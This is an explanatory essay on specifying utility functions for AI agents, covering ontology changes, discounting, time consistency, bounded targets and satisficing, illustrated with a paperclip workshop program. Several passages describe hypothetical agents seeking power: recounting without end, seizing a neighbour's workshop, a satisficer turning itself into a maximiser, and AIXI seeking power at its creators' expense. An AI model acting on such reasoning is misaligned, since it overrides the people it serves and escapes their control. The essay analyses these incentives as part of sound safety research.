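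His example is an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. It then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new model may not mention them. The agent now understands the region better but no longer knows how to score it.

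A utility function over states of the world can lose its meaning when the agent's model of the world changes. An agent like AIXI avoids this problem because its utility function is over observations, and the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since designers care about the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may manipulate. Such manipulation is harder when utility depends on the world.

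De Blanc's proposal is to translate the old utility function. For each state in the new model, the agent works out how likely it is to correspond to each state in the old one. The utility of the new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

u_new(s) = Σ φ(old state | s) · u_old(old state)

To find the probabilities φ, the agent looks for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, about both the effects of actions and what the sensors will show.

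De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to be in the right-hand cell. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second cell with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end has a utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as we would expect.

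The example is easy partly because an end of a corridor is still an end when the corridor gets longer. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. De Blanc's translation gives the fourth cell of the new corridor a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. This is reasonable if the goal was to be one step from the right-hand end, but if it was to be two steps from the left-hand end, the agent should stand in the middle cell. Both descriptions referred to the same cell in the old corridor, so we can't determine from the old utility function which one was the goal.

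De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, since people face the same problem.

### Complete worlds or events

One response is to question whether utility should be a function of complete worlds at all. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a "world" is a complete physical configuration of the universe, utility assigns a number to each world, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

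If the universe is made of quarks and the agent values beauty, a reductive utility function has to include a way to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. A paperclip maximiser would need a similar detector for paperclips, and would have to rebuild it whenever the theory of physics changed.

Demski prefers a framework by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns utilities to events. An event is anything the agent can consider true or false, such as "the tray holds 100 clips". It can leave the rest of the universe unspecified, so the agent doesn't need to be able to describe a complete world.

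Its utilities do have to fit together. If A and B can't both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" has to rank between them, a condition that Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, calls averaging. In numbers,

U(A or B) = (P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

For example, suppose "100 clips" has a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 100, and "40 clips" has a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 40. The event "either 100 or 40 clips" then has a utility of (30 + 4)/0.4 = 85.

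Demski illustrates the difference with an agent that gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A computer that reads the history of the universe day by day can output 10 once it finds a day when the agent presses the button. But if the agent never presses it, the computer reads forever and never outputs −10. This utility function therefore isn't computable, so the reductive view excludes it.

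An agent that assigns utilities to events needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never will, 1/4 that it will on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. After one day without a press, the probability of ever pressing it drops to 1/3, and after two days to 1/5. The agent's expected utility falls from 0 to about −3.3 and then to −6. Pressing the button now has a utility of 10, so the agent presses it on the first day.

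A critical review of Demski's essay agrees that the problem of ontology is real, but finds only a hint of a solution in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how it revises their utilities as it learns. The averaging formula alone doesn't determine the revised utilities. Suppose "100 clips" has a utility of 100, and the agent then learns to distinguish soft clips from stiff ones, which are equally likely. It could value both kinds at 100, or one at 150 and the other at 50. Both choices satisfy the formula, so the agent needs another way to extend its old values to the new distinction.

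The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and gives an example where switching to events doesn't help. If a randomly chosen computer program presses the button when it halts, no algorithm can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed. In a later comment, Demski concedes that he set up a false dichotomy, because an agent's utilities over worlds don't have to be computable. The argument for events therefore rests mainly on an agent's ability to think about tables and paperclips without first reducing them to particles, and doesn't depend on the button.

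In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, events can also include the agent's own actions. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, compare this framework with Savage's, in which an act is a function from states of the world to consequences. Savage's agent assigns no probabilities to its own acts and has to rank every such function, including one in which a coin toss determines whether there is a nuclear attack. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, "I make clips today" is an event like any other, and the agent can leave out events it considers impossible. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein don't claim that this solves every problem of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

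### End states, whole histories and actions

Once a utility function is about the world, it can still score different parts of what happens. It can score only the final state, everything that happens along the way, or what the agent itself does. Suppose the workshop program has a week and three plans:

- **Take wire.** It takes the neighbour's wire on Monday without asking, makes 300 clips and puts back the same amount of wire on Friday. This involves 20 hours of work at the press.
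- **Trade.** It trades its own wire for 200 finished clips and never runs the press.
- **Work.** It makes 100 clips from its own wire, which takes 40 hours at the press.

| Plan | End state: clips on Friday | Whole history: clips on Friday, or 0 if it took anything without asking | Actions: hours at the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take wire | **300** | 0 | 20 |
| Trade | 200 | **200** | 0 |
| Work | 100 | 100 | **40** |

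Each utility function leads to a different plan. The owner could describe any of the three programs as one that "makes paperclips", though the last would bend wire all week even if the clips fell into a furnace.

Formally, we could turn the second function into a score for the end state. The laws of physics are reversible, so a sufficiently detailed description of the world on Friday determines what happened on Monday. Steven Byrnes notes this in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* but considers it an irrelevant technicality. For him, an agent with preferences about future states decides by comparing how the world will be after it has finished a course of action, or long after. An agent with other kinds of preferences can also take into account what happens during the action.

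Byrnes writes that an agent that cares about the distant future looks like a determined goal-seeker. An agent that cares only about the next five seconds looks much less like one, especially if its preferences keep changing, and an agent that cares only about what it is doing right now doesn't look like one at all. The last kind of agent has no reason to gather resources for later, unless it likes gathering them.

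However, a utility function over histories can fit any behaviour, so saying that an agent maximises one can tell us nothing about what it will do. For any behaviour, we can give a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to the rest. The agent then maximises this function. Even an agent caught in a money pump, paying to trade in a circle, is rational if it values the trading itself. In a discussion of Byrnes's essay, one commenter accepts that utility over whole trajectories can encode anything, but suspects that an agent is useful only to the extent that it has preferences about how the world turns out.

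### AIXI with other utility functions

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's total reward with a much wider class of utility functions, partly because AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. Utility can be any continuous function of the agent's history, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to utility. They prove that a best strategy exists for any such function.

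If the utility function isn't continuous, there may be no best strategy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and gets utility 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Pressing at step 10 yields 0.9 and pressing at step 100 yields 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The utility function in Demski's button example is also discontinuous, yet pressing that button on any day is a best strategy. Continuity guarantees that a best strategy exists, but one can also exist without it.

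Wyeth and Hutter assign utility to histories of actions and observations, so the hidden state of the world is not an input. Their framework allows a utility function that rewards a picture of clips, or one that treats the picture as evidence that the tray is empty, but it does not include a method for writing the second.

Some of the hypotheses AIXI considers predict the history only up to a certain point and then stop, and the designer also has to choose how to interpret them. One interpretation is that the agent might die at that point, in which case the utility function has to score histories that end. Another is that the agent doesn't know what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter explore a cautious rule for this second case, under which the agent assumes the worst continuation.

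The best strategy can depend on whether the end of a history means death or only that the agent doesn't know what follows. In one example, a safe action yields a reward of 1, and a risky one yields 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The first step's reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the history means death, with no reward afterwards, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the agent just doesn't know what follows, the worst it can assume is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, because the environment never gives less. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent does that instead.

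## Does it matter when utility is counted?

The timing matters because plans produce their results at different times, and a utility function has to combine those results into one number. An agent that wants paperclips can count every clip it ever makes, only the clips that exist on some final date, or each clip in proportion to how long it lasts. It can also give later years less weight. Any of these choices can change which plan is best, and some of them lead an agent to abandon its plans or to put off acting forever.

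### Three plans for ten years

Suppose the workshop program has enough wire for one of three plans:

- **Plan A** makes 100 thin clips in year 1, which rust away before year 2.
- **Plan B** makes 40 coated clips in year 1, which last all ten years.
- **Plan C** spends nine years building a factory, which turns out 90 clips in year 10.

In the table, a paperclip-year is one clip existing for one year, and the discount factors apply once a year.

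| What the program counts | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips ever made | **100** | 40 | 90 |
| Clips that exist at the end of year 10 | 0 | 40 | **90** |
| Paperclip-years | 100 | **400** | 90 |
| Paperclip-years, discount factor 0.9 | 100 | **260** | 35 |
| Paperclip-years, discount factor 0.5 | **100** | 80 | 0.2 |

The first three rows each favour a different plan, but "make paperclips" fits all of them, so it is easy to choose one without noticing. In *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, Yudkowsky first describes an agent that wants the greatest number of paperclips to exist, without saying when they have to exist. His more detailed definition multiplies the number of paperclips by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. This is the third row with a much later deadline. If no clips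 survive past year 10, this agent chooses plan B. It also has a reason to guard its clips after making them, which an agent that counts clips ever made does not.

### Deadlines and discount factors

With a discount factor of γ, plan B is worth 40 · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹) and plan C is worth 90γ⁹. Plan B is better than plan A when the sum in brackets is above 2.5, which requires γ above about 0.60. Plan C is never the best plan for any γ between 0 and 1, because its clips arrive last and exist for only one year.

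Plan C does badly partly because the counting stops as soon as the factory opens. Suppose the factory keeps 90 clips in stock every year from year 10, and plan B's clips rust away after year 10. Without discounting, plan C overtakes plan B if the deadline is year 14 or later (450 paperclip-years against 400 in year 14). With a discount factor of 0.9 and no deadline, plan C is worth about 349 and plan B is still worth 260. The program therefore needs a discount factor, and either a deadline or an explicit decision to have none, before its goal determines a plan.

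Economists usually discount by a constant factor, which they call geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that it models a fixed interest rate and keeps the total finite for an agent that may live forever. It also fits an agent that has the same chance of dying at every step and doesn't care what happens after its death.

Suppose that at the end of each year the workshop has a 50% chance of burning down with all its clips. A program that doesn't discount then expects 100 paperclip-years from plan A, about 80 from plan B and 0.2 from plan C, the same figures as in the last row of the table. It therefore chooses plan A, just like a program with a discount factor of 0.5 and a fireproof workshop. Someone watching the program can't tell from this choice whether it gives the future little weight or expects a fire. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have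 argued that designers don't need an explicit discount factor, since the environment can already include the risks of delay.

Some goals don't fit any set of weights. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, point out that a discounted sum can't express a preference for a steady level of well-being over one that goes up and down. Suppose the owner prefers 40 clips in each of two years to 100 in either year alone. If the years have weights v and w, then 40v + 40w must be greater than both 100v and 100w. Adding the two conditions gives 80(v + w) > 100(v + w), which is impossible for positive weights. The owner's utility function therefore has to be defined over both years together.

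### Plans that the agent later abandons

An agent can also weigh the future in a way that makes it change its mind without learning anything new. Suppose the program divides the value of clips by 1 plus the number of years it has to wait for them, which is a form of hyperbolic discounting. It can have either 10 clips in year 5 or 15 clips in year 6.

In year 0, the 10 clips are worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and the 15 clips are worth 15/7, or about 2.1, so the program plans to wait for the 15. In year 4, both are worth 5. In year 5, the 10 clips are available at once and worth 10, while the 15 are a year away and worth 7.5, so the program takes the 10. Its choice changes even though nothing unexpected has happened and the formula is the same.

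People make similar reversals. According to Lattimore and Hutter, many would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks.

A geometric discounter doesn't do this. It prefers the 15 clips if 15γ > 10, or γ > 2/3, whether it decides in year 0 or year 5. An agent is time consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best for it now will still be best later.

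*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, by the economist Robert Strotz (1955), distinguishes two reasons to give utility on a date a particular weight. Champagne on 26 September may matter to someone because the date is a certain number of months away, or because it is their birthday. Only the first kind of weight changes as the date approaches. Strotz showed that if weights depend only on distance from the present, an agent sticks to its plans only if it discounts geometrically. An agent that does so divides its spending between 1957 and 1958 in the same way whether it decides in 1956 or 1957, because the weight of one year relative to the other stays the same.

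Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time consistent if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number a(k) such that

d(k, t) = a(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

In other words, the agent may rescale all its remaining weights as it gets older, which doesn't affect its choices, but it must keep their ratios the same.

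| Rule | Weight of a reward | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1, whenever it arrives | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to a fixed date, then 0 | Yes |
| Sliding horizon | 1 for the next few steps, then 0 | No |
| Geometric | γ raised to the power of the delay | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + delay) | No |
| Power | 1/tᵇ at step t, with b above 1 | Yes |

Power discounting is time-consistent because it assigns each weight to a fixed date. An agent that uses it also looks further ahead as it ages. *Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) reports simulations of geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in a simple environment, in which the agent behaved as the theory predicts.

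Small departures from time consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if an agent's discount weights change only slightly over its life, it loses little by changing its plans, judged by the standards it had at the start. Rounding errors in a geometric discount factor therefore don't cause serious trouble.

### What an inconsistent agent can do about it

According to Strotz, an agent that foresees its own change of mind can precommit by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz begins his paper with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz also describes a milder case of his own, in which he chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

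In year 0, the hyperbolic program values 15 clips in year 6 about 0.48 year-0 clips more than 10 clips in year 5. It would therefore give up nearly half a clip in year 0 for a lock that stops it from taking the 10.

If the agent cannot lock in its later choice, it can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. Suppose someone offers the program 2 clips in year 0 if it gives up its later choice. A program that expects to follow its plan to wait refuses, because that plan is worth 2.1. But in year 5 it takes the 10 clips instead of waiting, and those were worth 1.7 in year 0. A program that predicts it won't wait accepts the 2 clips.

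Lattimore and Hutter turn this second method into a game in which each time step has a player with its own weights. They prove that if rewards in the distant future contribute little enough, there is always a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* takes the same approach to an agent whose discount factor changes over time. Solving the game does not determine which player's preferences ought to count. Strotz compares this problem to weighing one person's welfare against another's, and doubts that "what the consumer wants" has a clear meaning here.

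### Waiting forever

A sliding horizon can be much worse than a single change of mind. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward only once. The reward is 1/2 if the agent collects it at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent weighs the present step and the next one equally and ignores everything after that.

At the first step, the agent plans to wait and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, the 3/4 available at the third is now within its horizon, so it waits again. It keeps waiting at every later step and never collects anything. A geometric discounter with a factor of 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step, because waiting any longer would reduce the discounted value of its reward.

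If the short-sighted agent knows how its later selves will choose, the game has two solutions. In one, the selves at odd steps collect the reward if it is still available, so the agent gets 1/2 at once. In the other, the selves at even steps do so, and the agent gets 2/3 at the second step. Either way, the agent does better than if it waited forever, but it needs some way to choose between the solutions. Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to use time-consistent weights.

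Programs that play board games often use a sliding horizon, searching a fixed number of moves ahead each turn. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious failures, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing for as long as the player delays.

An agent can also wait forever without being inconsistent. Suppose the workshop program can lend out its wire and get back 10% more each year. It can turn the stock into clips only once, making 100 clips this year, 110 next year, 121 the year after, and so on. Its utility is the total number of clips ever made, with no discounting and no deadline. Waiting another year always yields more clips, so no strategy is best and the program may never make any. The button that gives 1 − 1/t at step t raises the same problem.

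The button is the milder case, because its utility can't exceed 1 and an agent that presses it at step 100 gets within 0.01 of that. The utility of the growing stock of wire has no ceiling, so no stopping date comes close to the best possible result. Lattimore and Hutter rule out endless delay by assuming that the expected value of everything after step t shrinks to zero as t grows. They note that without this assumption there may not even be an approximately best strategy.

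A deadline solves the problem in the workshop. If only the first ten years count, the program lends out its wire until year 10 and then makes about 236 clips. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* likewise gives its agent a fixed lifetime, after which nothing counts. But someone has to choose the deadline, and that choice largely determines what the agent does.

Discounting solves the problem only if it outpaces the growth. Each year of waiting multiplies the discounted value of the stock by 1.1γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, this is 0.99, so the program makes its clips at once. If γ is slightly higher, at 0.95, it is 1.045, so waiting is always better and the program never makes a clip.

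An agent can delay forever even when it gains nothing by delaying. Suppose it wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. If it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it has no need to press it itself. The successor reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses it. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem about this kind of trust. If every theory in an endless series includes ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound, then the theories can all be true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Roughly, the agents can all consistently believe that someone will press the button, but only because the press is promised for a step beyond any that an agent reaches.

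### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider a civilisation that faces a choice like the one about the wire. They suggest that we may see no aliens because alien civilisations are "aestivating", which means sleeping through a hot season.

Suppose a civilisation wants to do as much computation as possible and doesn't care when. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. The civilisation can design computers that erase very little, but correcting errors still requires some erasure. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it will cool as the universe expands, levelling out at around 3 · 10⁻³⁰ degrees in about 1.4 trillion years. The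 same energy could then power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can today, so the mass-energy of the Earth could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe could now.

The argument holds only if the temperature levels out. If it kept falling forever, waiting would always be better and the civilisation would never start computing. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

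Waiting is also rational only if the discount rate is very low. A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is a growth rate of about 5 · 10⁻¹¹ a year, so a civilisation that discounts the future by more than one part in 20 billion a year should start now. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a sleeping civilisation would experience the wait as an instant. If it discounts by experienced time, it loses nothing by waiting.

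That reply addresses impatience, but a sleeping civilisation still faces accidents and rivals. A yearly chance of losing everything has the same effect as a discount rate, so even a risk of one in a billion a year would make waiting the worse choice. Sandberg and colleagues expect a mature civilisation to have removed most such risks, and suggest that it would leave machines on guard and add backup copies over time. Their explanation for why we see no aliens also assumes that civilisations much older than ours exist, that they can coordinate and hold their territory, and that we wouldn't notice them sleeping.

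Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept the goal but dispute the physics. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, somewhere else. The temperature of space matters only if the civilisation has to move that entropy into the background radiation. Erasure uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

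The present universe is full of negentropy, for example wherever a hot body is within reach of a cold one. An engine that runs on the temperature difference can erase bits and push the disorder into the colder body until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on the initial temperatures of the two bodies, not on the background radiation, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting. An agent that only counts total computation is therefore indifferent about when to use this negentropy, but even slight discounting makes it prefer to use it now.

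Bennett and colleagues find that a reason to wait returns only once the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. What remains is the difference between that matter, at temperature R, and the background, at temperature T. In their simplified model, the number of bits the civilisation can then erase is proportional to

R/T − 1 − ln(R/T).

If the matter is twice as warm as the background, this is about 0.31. If the civilisation waits until the background is ten times colder, it is about 16, or 52 times as much. A civilisation that uses up the difference at once can't make up the loss by using each later drop in temperature, because halving the size of the drops doubles their number but cuts the yield of each to a quarter.

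Even at that stage, the civilisation could use a little matter to wall off part of the background radiation and use it as another body for running its engine. The cooling of the universe therefore gives it another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that would otherwise be useless. The goal would favour expansion, with no need to stay inactive in the meantime, rather than the quiet, sleeping civilisations that Sandberg and colleagues expected. Bennett and colleagues leave out several features of the real universe, such as the thinning of the background radiation, and are unsure whether the reason to wait at this late stage would still apply in a more realistic model.

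## Is more always better?

More is always better for an agent whose utility rises with every extra paperclip, but how fast utility rises determines which risks the agent will take. A designer can also make utility level off, or stop rising once the agent reaches a target. A target doesn't reliably make the agent stop working, because the agent can still spend resources on becoming more certain that it has reached the target. If utility has no ceiling, tiny chances of enormous results can determine everything the agent does, or leave it unable to compare its options.

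### The shape of the function and attitudes to risk

Suppose the workshop program can have 70 paperclips for certain, or take a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.8 and none otherwise.

| Utility of n clips | 70 for certain | 100 with probability 0.8 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 70 | **80** | Gamble |
| √n | **8.37** | 8 | Sure thing |
| 1 if n is at least 60, otherwise 0 | **1** | 0.8 | Sure thing |
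| 1 if n is at least 90, otherwise 0 | 0 | **0.8** | Gamble |

The programs in the first two rows make the same choice when outcomes are certain, since both prefer more clips to fewer. They differ here because the square root grows more slowly as the number of clips rises. The first 70 clips add 8.37 to the second program's utility and the next 30 add only 1.63, so the gamble risks a lot of utility for a small gain. This program values the gamble the same as a certain 64 clips.

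Economists call a function that flattens out like this concave, and they call an agent with such a function risk-averse. If the function gets steeper instead, the agent is risk-seeking. With a utility of n², for example, the program would take the gamble even with only a 0.5 chance of success (an expected utility of 5,000 against 4,900), while a program that just counts clips would not (50 against 70).

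Expected utility theory has no separate parameter for caution, so the shape of an agent's utility function has to express its attitude to risk. Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, give an example from puzzle-solving programs. The choice is between a certain solution of 55 moves and a coin toss between 10 moves and 90, which has a lower average of 50. Two people who both prefer fewer moves can choose differently. Someone who gives 10, 55 and 90 moves utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 takes the certain solution, because the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5. Someone who is desperate for a short solution, and gives 55 moves only 0.1, tosses the coin.

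A target makes an agent cautious in some situations and reckless in others. The program with a target of 90 clips would gamble even if its chance of success were 1%, because 70 clips give it no utility.

The program's choice also depends on whether utility is a function of all the clips it has or only of the new ones. If the square-root program already has 1,000 clips and scores its total stock, the sure thing is worth √1,070, or 32.71, and the gamble is worth 32.86, so it now gambles. This happens because almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a small enough range.

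### Does a target make the agent stop?

Suppose the owner orders 100 clips, and the program's utility is 1 if the tray holds a complete order and 0 otherwise. It seems the program should make 100 clips and then do nothing.

Bostrom argues that an agent with a limited goal might still keep using more resources. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, he imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and to correct any mistake. Each further batch of tests helps less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing as long as doing so has no relevant downside for it and no other action has a higher expected utility. In *Superintelligence*, he adds that a reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed.

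This argument depends on the program being able to correct mistakes. Looking at a tray doesn't change how many clips are in it, and an agent can't expect a recount to raise its confidence on average. A recount raises the program's expected utility only because the program can replace any clip it finds missing.

Say the program is 99% confident that the order is complete, and each recount, with any repairs, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

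| Recount | Probability that the order is complete | Gain | Gain minus a cost of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.0085 |
| Second | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Third | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | −0.00041 |

If recounts carry no utility penalty, every one is worth making and the program never stops. If each carries a penalty of 0.0005, the program stops after two. Each tenfold reduction in the penalty makes only one more recount worthwhile, so at a millionth of the original penalty, the program stops after eight.

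That is reassuring only if the program's utility function includes the cost. If it gives no weight to the owner's electricity bill, the program will treat a recount that uses a month's electricity as free. Bostrom also expects the cost of getting more resources to keep falling as technology improves, so an agent could keep adding safeguards even though each one helped much less than the last.

The wording of the target also affects how many clips the program makes. Suppose each clip has a 1% chance of being faulty. If the program makes exactly 100, the chance that all of them are sound is only 37%. If the order is for at least 100 sound clips, the program can make 105 and raise the chance to 99.9%, and every further spare raises it slightly more. Limiting the number of clips that count therefore does not limit the number the program makes. An order for exactly 100 removes this reason to make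 spares, but then the program has to test clips and throw out any surplus.

### When extreme measures cost too much

Whether a rational agent would gather resources depends on what else it could do and what it would give up. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. This agent has no reason to improve its intelligence or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, notes that long-term investments are less valuable to agents with short time horizons or goals that take few resources to fulfil.

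Gallow's example is less clear once the milk has arrived, because the agent could then start checking that it really is milk. A fixed deadline would prevent this. If only the contents of the tray at noon on Friday count, no recount after noon can improve the score. But the program may still use a lot of electricity before noon. Afterwards every action has the same utility, so something other than the utility function has to make it switch off.

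Extreme measures also carry risks. After two recounts, the program is 99.99% confident that the order is complete. Suppose it could take over the neighbour's workshop, build a better counting machine and raise this to 99.999%, but with probability q the neighbour fights back and wrecks the order. The takeover is worthwhile only if q is below 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000. A program whose utility is the number of clips, and which could double its stock from 100 to 200 by the same takeover, would accept any q below one half. A commenter on Armstrong's essay below similarly argues that an agent with a modest target might prefer modest requests, because trying to take over the world would arouse opposition that could defeat it.

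So a target can make an agent much less willing to fight if fighting is risky. If the neighbour can't resist, q is zero and even a tiny gain in confidence is enough to make the agent fight. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that claims about instrumental convergence are more likely to predict what artificial agents do if they get a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. In many other situations, we can't rank an agent's options by power, so knowing that power is useful doesn't help us predict its choice.

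### Good enough

Another way to stop the recounts would be to have the program accept less than the highest possible probability. One participant in the reading group suggests 89 to 95% certainty. This is an example of what Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough and moving on to the next problem instead of trying to find the best one.

People do this because searching takes time and effort. Hansson and Mayer describe a general who must choose between two colonels. One will produce a brilliant and safe battle plan in three days, and the other a somewhat risky plan in three hours. If the general could have both plans now, he would almost certainly take the safer one, but when time is short he picks the second colonel.

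They also derive a paradox from the cost of searching. Suppose a solution is worth less the longer it takes to find. To verify that it has found the best solution, a program has to examine alternatives, which takes time and so lowers the solution's value. Even an agent with unlimited resources can't guarantee the best result if it prefers to use fewer of them.

Satisficing can look the same as maximising when searching uses up some of what the agent is maximising. Suppose the workshop program tries settings of the press one after another. Each setting yields between 0 and 100 clips, with every amount equally likely, and each trial uses up 2 clips. The program does best by accepting the first setting that yields at least 80. On average, it then needs five trials, which use up 10 clips, and the setting it accepts yields 90, for a net result of 80. If it accepts anything above 50, it nets an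 average of 71, and if it waits for at least 95, it nets 57.5.

To an observer, this program would look like a satisficer with a threshold of 80. A commenter on Althaus's *In Praise of Maximizing – With Some Caveats* (2015) remarks that an optimisation problem can include the cost of a search. But the program needed to know the cost of a trial and the probability of each yield to work out its threshold. A satisficer can pick a threshold without knowing either, which is useful for agents that lack the information or time to calculate the best one.

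### Would a satisficer become a maximiser?

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers a satisficer that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If its utility is the number of clips and its target is 9, it is content when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. It then has no reason to make more clips or to recount the ones it has.

But Armstrong thinks this agent has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. Other things being equal, an agent that maximises a utility function gets at least as much expected utility as one that satisfices it, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. So if the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its target, it could leave the plan to the maximiser it becomes. This may be simpler if it can easily rewrite itself. It could also build a separate maximiser, which might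 carry on after the satisficer's target was reached.

A commenter, BruceyB, gives an example in which rewriting is the only way to succeed. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because they meet her target, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

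She wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a complete strategy in advance and stick to it. The strategy "Turn down the 9 if I win" has an expected value of 9, so she would adopt it and play as a maximiser would. In other games, several strategies might reach her target, and she could choose one that a maximiser would reject.

Other commenters object that the argument depends on what "satisficer" means. The target can apply to the expected number of clips or to the number itself:

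| Option | Expected clips | Expected clips, counting at most 9 in any outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 9 clips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 10¹⁰¹ clips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise none | 10 | 9 · 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

Armstrong's satisficer uses the first column and accepts either option, even though the gamble almost certainly leaves it with nothing. An agent that uses the second column rejects the gamble. This agent is an ordinary maximiser with a capped utility function. If Sally were one, she would have no reason to change, because 9 clips and 10 clips would be equally good to her. In his replies, Armstrong accepts that satisficers of the first kind tend to become maximisers and that those of the second kind are maximisers already, and he regards the remaining dispute as one about words.

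The capped maximiser still has a reason to recount, whereas Armstrong's satisficer doesn't. But the satisficer's target doesn't determine which acceptable option it takes, and one of those options may be building a dangerous maximiser. Requiring that expected utility never fall below the target doesn't help either. One participant points out that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, since its estimate can't fall without new information. A safe satisficer therefore needs a further rule for choosing among acceptable options. Quantilizers are an attempt to supply one, by choosing at random from the better options.

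### Prizes without a ceiling

An agent with no target and no ceiling has a different problem. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 clips if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chance of each prize halves as the prize doubles, so the expected number of clips is

½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

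which is infinite. A program that counts clips would give up any finite number of them to play once, even though it has a 75% chance of winning 4 clips or fewer.

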